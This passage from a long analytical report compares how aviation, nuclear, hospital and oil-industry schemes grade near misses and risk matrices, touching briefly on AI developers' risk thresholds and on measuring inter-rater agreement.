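Adding up barrier weights makes sense only if the barriers are largely independent. In the European scheme, two points of weight generally reduce the numerical value tenfold, so one point divides it by about 3.2 (√10). If these reductions were failure probabilities, a barrier with a weight of 1 would fail about one time in 3, a weight of 2 one time in 10, a weight of 3 one time in 32, and a weight of 5 one time in 316. Adding the weights would then amount to multiplying the probabilities, which is correct only if one barrier's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The Commission doesn't present the weights as failure probabilities, but anyone who treats an X1 as a hundred times riskier than an X3 is making a similar assumption.

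Nuclear plants have had failures that break the assumption that barriers fail independently. If a plant has three emergency feedwater pumps that each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. At the Kewaunee plant in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of both motor-driven pumps and the turbine-driven one. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 3%. In the same year, an engineer at Browns Ferry who was using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire in the cables. The fire disabled every emergency core cooling system in one of the plant's reactors, and the NRC put the probability of core damage at 40%.

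People checking the same thing can also make the same mistake. In Nisula's example, mechanics connect an aircraft's flight controls the wrong way round. The mechanics should check the controls afterwards, and the pilots should check them again before take-off. Nisula estimates that each check would miss the error one time in 100, but notes that the pilots' check could fail for the same reasons as the mechanics'. If the checks were independent, both would miss the error one time in 10,000. If the pilots missed half of the errors the mechanics had missed, both checks would fail one time in 200, or 50 times as often.

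The NRC also looks for unrelated failures that overlap in time. In one of its examples, an emergency generator fails a monthly test, and engineers find that it had been unable to work since the previous test. The plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five days that month, so neither was available. Analysts assess those five days separately from the days when only one generator was unavailable. They can still miss some overlaps, because they search at most a year of earlier event reports and plants often don't have to report the failure of one of several duplicate systems.

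### Barriers that nobody tested

When a barrier stops an event early, the barriers behind it usually don't have to act, so the grader has to make an assumption about whether they would have worked. Suppose a controller in the near collision noticed the conflict early and nobody knows whether the onboard warning was working. If the grader assumes it was, the event is an X4, which is yellow and has a value of 100. If the grader assumes it had failed, the sum falls from 7 to 4, and the event is an X2, which is red and has a value of 10,000. The regulation allows either assumption and doesn't specify a default.

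Another of the NRC's examples shows how such an assumption can be wrong. A reactor shuts down unexpectedly, its main systems work, and it doesn't need a backup cooling system. Twenty days later, the backup system fails a test, and engineers conclude that it would not have worked during the shutdown either. Anyone grading the event on the day would have had good reason to count the backup as a remaining barrier. Calculating a European grade a second time without the assumed barriers could show how much it relies on such assumptions.

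The weights are also a convention. The Commission's regulation does not derive them from accident records, and they are the same for every type of accident. A warning has a weight of 3 whether the pilots respond with a minute or a second to spare. An ARMS grader could consider that difference when judging how robust the barriers were, but two graders might judge it differently. Fixed weights remove that source of disagreement, though they may be wrong for a particular event.

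The NRC's probabilities have a stronger basis because analysts use a model of the particular plant, but they also depend on the analysts' choices. In 1979, the St. Lucie plant lost outside power during a hurricane and one of its emergency generators failed. The reactor was already shut down, which made the situation less dangerous. The analysts assumed a 75% probability that the same event could have occurred with the reactor running. An ARMS grader would have assumed the reactor was shut down, because that was part of the circumstances.

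Changes in the models can also affect the figures. The NRC has included earthquakes in all its analyses of degraded conditions since 2018 and began including high winds in 2020, so the same broken pump could get a higher probability today than in 2016, even if the plant had not changed. Most of the NRC's plant models still lack internal fires, internal floods or both, so analysts assess those dangers separately, often without an exact number.

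### The limits that ICAO admits

ICAO's 2024 guidance describes the ARMS method as simple and practical, and argues that it is less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix because graders don't have to estimate how likely the event was. Judging the barriers is still somewhat subjective. ICAO expects specialists to keep this subjectivity small, but cites no study comparing the grades different people gave the same events.

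ICAO also lists several limitations. An organisation must have a model of its own barriers before it can grade anything. The ARMS group designed the method only for aviation, so a company grading an AI agent's blocked command would first have to identify the agent's barriers. The method covers only past events, so an organisation needs a separate process to assess future risks.

ICAO describes the method as "built on a linear model of accident causation", which it says is at odds with systems thinking. In a linear model, an event passes one barrier after another until something stops it or an accident happens. But a barrier can create danger. At Browns Ferry, the engineer whose candle started the fire was checking a seal in a firewall. A grader who only counts the barriers left after an event cannot record that a barrier helped cause it.

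The ARMS group no longer meets, nobody has taken over responsibility for its method, and ICAO says the process has not been reviewed since 2010.

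## How hospitals triage close calls

Hospitals that use the Safety Assessment Code (SAC), a method from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), grade a close call by how badly it could have ended and how often similar events happen. The score determines whether a team investigates it. Unlike the main aviation schemes for grading single events, the SAC doesn't take account of the barriers that were left.

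### From report to score

Suppose a nurse at a VA hospital draws up 80 units of insulin instead of 8, a colleague notices before the injection, and one of them enters the event in VA's electronic reporting system. The hospital's patient safety manager then decides whether the report describes a genuine safety event or close call, determines its severity, and has 14 days to get it investigated and finalised. VA OIG's *Deficiencies in the Patient Safety Program and Oversight* (2023), an inspector general's report on a hospital in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, describes this process.

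The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix* has four severity categories. For patients, they are roughly:

- **Catastrophic:** death or major permanent loss of function.
- **Major:** a lesser permanent loss of function, disfigurement, surgery, or a longer stay or more care for more than three patients.
- **Moderate:** a longer stay or more care for up to three patients.
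- **Minor:** no longer stay and no extra care.

If the event injured someone, the manager grades the patient's actual condition. If it was a close call, the manager grades "the most likely 'worst case', systems level scenario". For example, the manager might choose "catastrophic" for a close call with an insulin overdose, because an overdose can lower blood sugar enough to kill.

The manager then chooses a probability. "Frequent" means several times in a year, "occasional" several times in one to two years, "uncommon" sometime in two to five years, and "remote" sometime in five to 30 years. VA prefers figures from the hospital's own records but accepts an informal opinion from experienced staff or, failing that, an educated guess. Suppose the manager chooses "remote". VA's matrix then gives the score:

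| Severity | Remote | Uncommon | Occasional | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Major | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The caught overdose scores 3, the highest risk. According to *RCAs in the rehab department* (2022), the VA gives a full root cause analysis only to adverse events that score 3.

### How the imagined outcome decides the score

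Every catastrophic event scores 3 and every minor one scores 1, however often they happen. Probability affects the score only in the two middle severity rows, and only if the event is frequent. Moving one level in severity changes the score in eight of 12 cases, compared with two of 12 for moving one level in probability.

If the manager had instead imagined that the patient would need only sugar and a day of closer monitoring, the outcome would be moderate, which scores 1, or 2 if it is frequent. So the same syringe leads to a full investigation or to none, depending on which outcome the manager imagines.

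VA's phrase is ambiguous, because "most likely" suggests the most credible accident outcome and "worst case" suggests the worst credible one. Suppose that 19 in 20 patients who received the overdose would recover after a day of extra care and one in 20 would die. The most likely outcome would then be moderate, and the worst credible outcome would be catastrophic unless the credibility threshold were above 5%. VA's matrix has no stated threshold, and its probability columns can't replace one, because a death that staff expect once in 30 years scores the same as one they expect several times a year. A manager who considers a death too far-fetched can therefore lower the score only by choosing a lower severity.

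Later versions changed the wording. VA's 2008 handbook replaced "most likely" with "reasonable". The Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix*, a Massachusetts adaptation, also drops "systems level". Its example is a suicide attempt interrupted by staff, which it rates catastrophic because the worst case is death. None of these versions gives a number for how likely the imagined outcome has to be.

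The choice matters because most reported errors cause no harm. VA OIG's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's National Patient Safety Program* (2009) quotes an Institute for Healthcare Improvement estimate of 90 to 95%. The inspectors also found that scores varied among staff. During reviews in fiscal year 2007, some hospitals corrected their scores and then began root cause analyses that the original scores would not have required.

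VA's rule can also rank a harmless event above a harmful one. Suppose nobody had noticed the insulin error, and the patient received all 80 units, recovered after treatment and stayed an extra day. Because the injury is real, the manager would grade the patient's condition as moderate, and the score would usually be 1. The hospital would have to investigate the overdose a colleague stopped but not the one the patient received.

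### Taking the worse of two grades

The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), American guidance on root cause analysis, avoids this problem. The grader works out both the actual and the potential severity and uses whichever is worse. The overdose that reached the patient would then score 3 as well, provided the grader imagined a death in both cases. The title stands for "root cause analysis and action", and the guidance includes a modified version of VA's matrix with five worked examples:

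| Event | Actual severity | Potential severity | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient slides off a shower chair and hits his face, hip and shoulder, but breaks nothing | Minor | Catastrophic | Occasional | 3 |
| A heart monitor's alarm fails, and the patient, who had a do-not-resuscitate order, dies | Not applicable | Catastrophic | Uncommon | 3 |
| An MRI scanner's magnet pulls in a patient's oxygen cylinder, which hits nobody | Moderate | Catastrophic | Uncommon | 3 |
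| A falling can breaks bones in a kitchen worker's foot | Moderate | Major | Occasional | 2 |
| A cleaner finds poisonous plants in a children's waiting room | Minor | Moderate | Uncommon | 1 |

If the five were scored with the same probabilities but only their actual severity, four would score 1 and the alarm failure would get no score. Scoring them by potential severity separates them, and the first three require a full review.

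The alarm example suggests what "systems level" means. The failed alarm made no difference to this patient, because staff would not have resuscitated him anyway and the nurses had seen the abnormal heart rhythm. The grader therefore imagines the same failure with another patient and no nurse watching. In the ARMS group's method for airlines, the grader keeps the circumstances as they were. A hospital learns more about the monitor from VA's approach, but the grader has to decide how far to change the facts, because with enough changes almost any equipment fault could kill someone.

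In the plant example, the grader applies a credibility threshold without stating it. The grader rejects death as the outcome because fatal poisonings of this kind are extremely rare in children, and chooses an inflamed mouth or throat instead. The score of 1 means the hospital doesn't have to hold a review, but it still removes the plants and changes its contract with the supplier.

The examples are less consistent about probability. For the fall, the grader estimates how often such a patient would suffer a catastrophic outcome. For the scanner, the grader estimates how often someone brings in a metal object that could cause one, which should happen more often than the catastrophe. The difference doesn't affect either score, because both events are in the catastrophic row. The Foundation says that probability is usually the most subjective part of the process and that the matrix limits its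 effect. But limiting it gives more weight to the choice of outcome, which is also subjective. In the main text, the Foundation asks for a "plausible" outcome, while the examples refer to the "most likely worst case".

### Western Australia and the medication error index

Western Australia doesn't use probability. WA Health (2024) sorts incidents into three classes by actual or potential harm, numbered in the opposite order to VA's. SAC 1 covers serious harm or death, SAC 2 moderate harm, and SAC 3 minor harm or none. A near miss goes into the same class as the injury it could have caused, so the caught insulin overdose is SAC 1 if it could have led to serious harm or death.

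A SAC 1 near miss also brings nearly the same duties as a SAC 1 injury. The hospital must notify the state's patient safety unit within seven working days and send it a completed investigation report within 45 working days of notifying it. The hospital must then send a progress report within six months and an evaluation within a year. The main difference is that the process for telling the patient about a near miss is less formal. The hospital has 60 working days to investigate SAC 2 and SAC 3 incidents locally, and a completed incident form can serve as the final report.

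This rule is simpler than VA's, but "could have" is broader than "most likely worst case". If staff take it literally, they can put any drug error that could conceivably have caused death into SAC 1, and the rule has no likelihood rating to move the error to a less serious category.

By contrast, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American group of health organisations, classifies drug errors by their actual effect, using an index of nine categories lettered A to I. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, such as the confusing nitroglycerin label. B covers errors that didn't reach the patient, and C covers those that did but caused no harm. D covers errors that required monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it. E to H cover increasingly serious harm, and I covers errors that may have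 contributed to or caused a death.

The caught insulin overdose is a B, and so is a vitamin tablet caught before a nurse gives it to the wrong patient. In the Pennsylvania case, where a nurse noticed the same tenfold error while pushing the plunger, some insulin had probably entered the patient. That error would be a C if it did no harm, or a D if staff had to monitor or treat the patient to prevent harm. For harmless errors, the letter therefore reflects how far the error got, not how dangerous the dose was.

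The schemes give the caught overdose very different grades:

| Scheme | What the grader considers | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| VA code | Death as the most likely worst case | 3, the highest |
| VA code | A day of extra care as the most likely worst case | 1, or 2 if frequent |
| RCA2 | The worse of no actual harm and a plausible death | 3, the highest |
| Western Australia | Whether it could have caused serious harm or death | SAC 1, the highest |
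| NCC MERP | Whether it reached the patient | B, second lowest of nine |

The NCC MERP grade is the easiest to verify, because staff can usually check it against the patient's record. It suits a hospital that wants to count how many errors get past its checks. It is a poor way to choose what to investigate, because a hospital that only looked into category E and above would never investigate a caught error. A hospital could record the NCC MERP letter for what happened and, separately, an estimate of how severe the harm could have been.

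### Workload

A root cause analysis takes far more time than scoring an event. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends that one person, not a committee, score each event within 72 hours, and that a team of four to six people then carry out any root cause analysis. The team needs several meetings of one and a half to two hours, plus time for interviews and research. If five people met four times for two hours, the meetings alone would take 40 working hours.

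The Foundation says close calls are 10 to 300 times as common as the harmful events they precede, but that reviewing them would not overwhelm a hospital, because the hospital can design its matrix around its resources. That solves the practical problem, but it means that a score of 3 partly reflects how many reviews the hospital has the resources to do. Hospitals can also analyse similar close calls together every three or six months. VA has used aggregated reviews for falls, drug events, suicide attempts and missing patients.

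According to VA OIG, between 2000 and 2009 VA's safety managers reported more than 400,000 events for aggregated review and 154,000 safety reports or close calls. Staff carried out more than 10,000 root cause analyses, or roughly one for every 55 events. The totals don't separate close calls from injuries, so we can't tell what share of the analyses began with a close call. Many followed actual harm, since the ten most common subjects from mid-2005 to mid-2008 included outpatient suicides and other deaths. Woodier found that organisations in the English health service concentrated on incidents and paid limited attention to near misses.

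The number of analyses a VA hospital does depends on a yearly minimum as well as on scores. VA OIG's *Review of Veterans Health Administration's Multi-Tiered Patient Safety Program* (2023) describes a minimum of eight safety analyses a year at each hospital, including root cause analyses and assessments of risks that haven't yet caused an event. A hospital with few high scores still has to find enough subjects to meet the minimum.

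Triage can also fail before anyone judges how bad an event could have been. In September 2021, the Tuscaloosa hospital had about 160 reports past the 14-day limit. Its former safety manager blamed a large caseload and a lack of staff, but the inspectors concluded that the manager had been derelict and that supervisors had not checked the work. In a sample of reports, the inspectors found similar events in different categories and some events that the manager had failed to flag for further analysis.

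### Whether it reduced harm

An investigation can prevent harm only if the hospital changes something as a result, and many of the changes VA hospitals proposed were weak. VA's safety centre rated a sample of the actions hospitals proposed after root cause analyses between October 2004 and June 2008. It judged 52% weaker, 25% intermediate and 23% stronger. Retraining staff is a typical weaker action, while redesigning equipment so that the error is impossible is a stronger one. VA's Office of Inspector General also found that hospital managers didn't consistently carry out the recommended actions or check whether they had worked.

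*RCAs in the rehab department* gives a better figure for VA's rehabilitation services, where 88% of the analyses included strong or intermediate action plans. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 88% counts whole analyses and the other figure counts individual actions. An analysis with one intermediate action and three weak ones could count towards the 88%.

There is much less evidence about patients. In *The Veterans Affairs root cause analysis system in action* (2002), Bagian and colleagues reported that VA's new method had shifted attention from individual mistakes to weaknesses in the system, but they left open whether the resulting actions worked. Seven years later, VA OIG called the goal of preventing harm "laudable but difficult to measure" and suggested that VA adopt measurable goals. Measurement is difficult partly because safety work usually changes how staff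 provide care, and the resulting data cover few patients. The director of VA's safety centre agreed that the goal was hard to measure, but cited the centre's safety alerts as examples of hazards that VA had found and eliminated.

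## What risk matrices get wrong

Even if a grader picks a sensible outcome and estimates its likelihood correctly, a risk matrix can still put events in the wrong order.

### One oil well, several rankings

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014) shows this with an example from the oil industry. Drilling fluid is leaking away in a section of a well, and engineers have to decide which of three possible outcomes to deal with first. Their matrix has six categories for probability and six for cost, both numbered 1 to 6. They multiply the two numbers to get a risk score.

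| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Expected loss | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 |

The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost. The blowout has about twice the expected loss of either of the others, but it gets the lowest score, so the engineers would deal with it last.

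One reason is that very different risks share a category. The top cost category starts at $20 million and has no upper limit. If a blowout cost $50 billion, roughly what Thomas and colleagues say BP lost in the Macondo disaster, the expected loss would be $2.5 billion, and the score would still be 12. Cells with limits on every side are also broad. The cell for the severe loss of fluid covers probabilities from 20% to 40% and costs from $1 million to $5 million, so its expected losses range from $0.2 million to $2 million.

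A tiny change can also move an outcome into a different category. The 10% chance of losing well control is at the top of the third probability category. At 10.1%, the score would rise from 15 to 20 and the colour would change from yellow to red, although the expected loss would rise by only 1%.

Multiplying the category numbers is also a problem because they are *ordinal*, which means they show the order of the categories but not the distance between them. A blowout costs four times as much as a loss of well control, but its cost category is 6 instead of 5, an increase of only a fifth. Some companies number the categories in reverse, so 1 is the worst and the lowest product is the most urgent. The fluid loss then scores 2 × 3 = 6, the loss of well control 4 × 2 = 8, and the blowout 5 × 1 = 5. The blowout moves from last place to first, although the probabilities and costs are the same.

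The ranking also depends on where the designer cuts the axes. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest probability category at 1% or less and made each later limit n times the one before. They then varied n, which gives these scores:

| n | Severe loss of fluid | Loss of well control | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 2.20 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.25 | 24 | 20 | 18 |

Losing well control ranks first when n is 2.15, last when n is 2.20, and second when n is 2.25. Raising n from 2.15 to 2.20 moves one of the category limits from 9.9% to 10.6%, so losing well control, with a probability of 10%, drops into a lower category. At 2.25, another limit passes 5%, and the blowout drops into a lower category too.

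To see how common such problems are, Thomas and colleagues searched a library of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They narrowed these to 30 that were published since 2000, recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Five of the 30 numbered their categories in descending order. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in two papers and more than once in ten years in another. In eight papers, an outcome in a yellow cell could have a higher expected loss than outcomes in red cells.

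This is good evidence that published matrix designs are flawed, but weaker evidence that they lead to bad decisions, because Thomas and colleagues didn't check whether companies had dealt with the wrong danger first. They also knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

All 30 papers broke at least one of the design rules in Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He then asked what a matrix must at least get right.

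Cox measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and defines risk as their product. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the paper, sets out three conditions:

1. Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a higher product than every hazard in a green cell.
2. Betweenness: if probability and severity both rise gradually, a hazard can't go from green to red without passing through another colour.
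3. Consistent colouring: hazards with equal products get the same colour, as far as possible.

No grid can fully meet the third condition. Hazards with the same product lie along a curve, while the cells have straight edges, so a curve will pass through cells of different colours. Cox therefore applies the condition strictly to red and green cells only, and lets yellow cells contain a mixture.

Under the first condition, red and green cells can't share an edge. Suppose hazards with a probability above 0.5 are green if their severity is below 0.5 and red if it is above. A green hazard with a severity of 0.45 and a probability of 0.95 then has a higher product (0.43) than a red one with 0.55 for both (0.30). A matrix therefore needs at least three colours. A red cell also can't be in the lowest category on either axis, because it would include hazards with a product close to zero.

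With all three conditions, every cell in the lowest category on either axis must be green, and no cell in the second-lowest may be red. That leaves only one way to colour a four-by-four matrix with three colours:

| Likelihood | Lowest severity | Second | Third | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Third | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Second | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
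| Lowest | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Cox's rules make a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood category green, whereas VA's matrix gives even a remote catastrophe its highest score. VA's choice can be reasonable because its "remote" category stops at once in 30 years, while Cox's lowest category goes down to zero. If a hospital considers a death 1,000 times as bad as an extra day in bed, one death in 30 years is as bad as about 33 extra days every year. Cox's ban on red cells in the lowest categories therefore depends on where those categories begin, unlike his rule that red and green cells can't share an edge.

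### A matrix that is always wrong

Cox also found a case in which a matrix does worse than guessing. Split both axes at 0.5 to make four cells. A hazard is high if both its values are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Then take a set of hazards whose probability is always 0.75 minus their severity:

| Severity | Probability | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
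| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

If severity is s, probability is 0.75 − s and their product is s × (0.75 − s). The product peaks at about 0.141, when s is 0.375, and falls on either side. The low hazards, with s from 0.25 to 0.5, all have products of at least 0.125, while the medium hazards all lie outside that range and have products below 0.125. No hazard is high, because two values that add up to 0.75 can't both be above 0.5.

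Every medium hazard is therefore a smaller risk than every low one. Someone comparing a medium hazard with a low one would be right half the time by tossing a coin, but always wrong by trusting the matrix. The same reversal happens if the two values add up to any fixed number above 0.5 and below 1.

### Why imagining the worst invites the reversal

The reversal occurs only among hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. The possible outcomes of a single event follow this pattern, because the chance of at least 100 deaths can't be higher than the chance of at least three. A grader who imagines a worse outcome therefore raises the severity and usually lowers the likelihood.

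In Cox's example, suppose a grader imagines an outcome with a severity of 0.35 and a probability of 0.40. Their product is 0.14 and the rating is low. If the grader instead considers the worst credible outcome, with a severity of 0.60 and a probability of 0.15, the product falls to 0.09 but the rating rises to medium. If one hospital department grades moderate outcomes and another grades the worst credible ones, the second could get higher ratings for smaller risks.

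The pattern also appears across hazards, because people work hardest to prevent the most serious ones. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested whether this causes reversals in practice. They plotted 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, mostly using data on Canadian blood donors from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's example requires.

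The matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, with higher products for those rated medium than for those rated low. Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after they generated four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these points were rated medium, with products of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus rated low had an estimated product of 10. The study shows that a reversal can happen with realistic numbers, but not that it is common. The low category was also very broad, with products from 0.003 to 3.

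Deciding whether a matrix has ranked two hazards correctly requires a judgment about how much worse one harm is than the other, because the product of probability and severity depends on the severity scores. Vatanpour and colleagues gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus, in their mildest category, a severity of 10. TT virus was so much more common that its product was 3, compared with 0.1 for HIV. If they had scored HIV as 100 times more severe, its product would have been 10, and it would have ranked above TT virus.

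### Mixing up two likelihoods

A common mistake is to combine the severity of the worst outcome with the likelihood of the event that could trigger it. Suppose nurses in a hospital misread the nitroglycerin label 12 times a year, colleagues catch 99 in 100 of the mistakes, and one in 20 patients who swallow the tablets dies. These figures are invented. The expected number of deaths is:

12 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.006 a year, or about one in 167 years

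A grader who chooses "death" for severity and "frequent" for likelihood, because nurses often misread the label, has in effect assumed 12 deaths a year, which is 2,000 times too many. In the small hospital matrix used earlier for the nitroglycerin error, this would raise the rating from high to extreme.

The mistake also hides the effect of barriers. If the hospital added a check that caught nine in ten of the remaining errors, deaths would fall by 90%, but the rating would stay the same because nurses would misread the label just as often. The National Patient Safety Foundation's scanner example comes close to this mistake, because the grader counts how often someone brings in a dangerous metal object.

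One cause may be that organisations don't specify what they are rating. *Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices* (Baybutt, 2015) lists the choice between "hazard scenarios or hazardous events" among the problems with matrices in the chemical industry. A misread label is an event, while a scenario is the whole sequence in which a nurse misreads the label, nobody notices, and the patient swallows the tablets and dies. A grader who writes down the sequence can estimate each step and is less likely to stop at the first.

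An organisation can also overrate unlikely catastrophes without making this mistake. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes company matrices that rate severe but unlikely accidents too cautiously, which can lead companies to add safeguards they may not need.

### How people read matrices

Most criticism of risk matrices is mathematical, but *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments on whether people understand them. In the first, 1,426 people in Britain looked at hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats. They answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks had been reduced more in likelihood. The questions were difficult because each likelihood category was about five times as high as the one before.

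| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Matrix with cells that grow towards the high end | 7.75 |
| Short text | 7.21 |

Only the matrix with growing cells was significantly better than the text, and the difference was small. In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, Sutherland and colleagues also changed the labels on the axes. Some people saw categories numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each step was a fivefold increase. The first group averaged 7.61 and the second averaged 10.39. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the new numbers off the axis.

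The labels mattered more than the grid. With the new labels and a separate key, people who read text averaged 10.91, slightly more than the 10.32 for the standard matrix. But the participants were members of the public comparing risks that the researchers had already placed, so the experiments don't show whether better labels would help a safety manager choose the right cell.

Colours can also affect which risks people choose to reduce. According to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre in Cambridge, where Sutherland and colleagues did their research, colour biases people, most strongly those who are good with numbers. In the drilling matrix, a manager who wants fewer red cells would rather cut the chance of losing well control from 10.1% to 10% than from 20% to 10.1%. The first cut would save an expected $12,500 and change the cell from red to yellow, while the second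 would save about $1.2 million and leave the cell red.

### The case for keeping them

Defenders of matrices mostly value them for organising a discussion. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that matrices produce quick results in a workshop and help people set priorities somewhat more consistently, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* adds that a matrix can bring the main risks to senior managers' attention without giving them too much detail. Thomas and colleagues, who want oil companies to stop using matrices, accept that using one may be better than doing nothing.

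Talbot also objects that critics have tested badly designed matrices and vague descriptions of risks. This is a fair response to some of the faults, since a company can define "frequent", number its categories in one direction and tell graders to estimate the likelihood of the whole scenario. The risk researcher Nijs Jan Duijm recommends colours that reflect a steady rise in risk with both severity and likelihood. But no design can remove the edges between categories or stop unequal risks from sharing a cell.

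The most useful repair is to make the axes logarithmic, so that each category covers the same multiple, such as a tenfold range. The grader then adds the category numbers instead of multiplying them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(probability × severity) = log(probability) + log(severity)

Suppose each axis has four categories, numbered 0 to 3, and each category spans a factor of ten. A cell is green if its two category numbers add up to 0 or 1, yellow if they add up to 2, and red if they add up to 3 or more. The highest product of likelihood and severity in any green cell then equals the lowest in any red cell, since both are 1,000 times the lowest on the matrix, so no green hazard can be a greater risk than a red one. The rarest category can also contain a red cell, because it no longer goes down to zero.

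Even in a logarithmic matrix, each cell covers a hundredfold range of products of likelihood and severity, so a yellow hazard can be a greater risk than a red one. The top severity category also needs an upper limit. The FAA's matrix is logarithmic, but it puts three deaths and 110 deaths in the same severity category.

Organisations can also change how they present the matrix. The UK government used a matrix with growing cells in its 2020 National Risk Register. In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz asked healthcare professionals to try a version that shows uncertainty as an interval on each axis. For a near miss, an interval that crosses several cells would show that the rating depends on a guess.

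Thomas and colleagues would replace matrices with formal decision analysis, which uses the probabilities and costs directly. That would have put the blowout first in their example. Decision analysis works less well when the probabilities are guesses, as they often are for near misses, because a precise expected loss can look more reliable than it is. A guest post published by Wolters Kluwer suggests spending less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more time mapping possible accidents and checking the controls that prevent them. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep the matrix but use it to "inform, but not drive" decisions.

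### AI developers' risk thresholds

AI companies face the same choices when they decide how much risk to accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' published policies on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The researchers wanted each company to state its maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity, the two quantities in a risk matrix.

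All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining this limit, including Anthropic, which had the highest overall score at 34%. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If one reviewer thinks "severe" starts at ten deaths and another thinks it starts at 10,000, a "severe" accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 could mean 0.01 expected deaths a year or 10. When a threshold states no probability, reviewers can also confuse two likelihoods. One might consider how often people try to misuse a model, and another how often they would succeed in causing a catastrophe.

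Suppose a company instead promised to keep the yearly chance of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10,000. Reviewers would know what to estimate. But the same limit would apply to an accident that killed 1,000 people and one that killed a million, although at that probability the expected deaths would be 0.1 a year for the first and 100 for the second. The company could fix this by setting a lower probability limit for each tenfold increase in deaths.

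The scores Stelling and colleagues gave the companies also have one of a matrix's weaknesses. On the criterion of having an executive in charge of risk, Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar position in detail, while three companies got 25% for only mentioning a related role. A detailed description isn't necessarily three times as good as a mention, but the overall scores are based on weighted criteria like this one. Suppose one company scored 75% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 25% on both. The first would lead by 37.5% to 25%. If a detailed description earned 40% instead, the first would fall to 20%, behind the second.

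## Whether graders agree about harm that did not happen

Even a well-designed matrix depends on someone choosing the right cell. Researchers test how consistently people choose by having several people grade the same events and measuring *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often their grades match.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of events that two graders put in the same category. It can be high even when the graders disagree about every event that matters. Suppose two managers read the same 100 close calls and mark those that could have killed someone. Each marks five, but only one close call is on both lists:

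| | Second manager: could have killed | Second manager: could not |
|---|---|---|
| First manager: could have killed | 1 | 4 |
| First manager: could not | 4 | 91 |

They agree on 92 of the 100. But two people who each marked five at random would agree on about 90.5, because 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this by comparing the agreement above chance with the most there could have been:

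κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. The managers' kappa is low because they agree on only one of the nine close calls that either of them thought could have killed someone.

When the grades have an order, a *weighted* kappa gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring grade. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a clinician and a pair of language models graded the severity of 20 facts. They chose the same grade for 14 facts and neighbouring grades for the other six. If a neighbouring grade counts as half right, the observed agreement is 85% and the expected agreement is 59.5%, so kappa is 0.255 / 0.405, or 0.63. With only 20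 facts, the 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 0.86. *Krippendorff's alpha* (α) is a similar measure that also works for more than two graders.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the events:

ICC = variance between events / (variance between events + variance between graders + remaining error)

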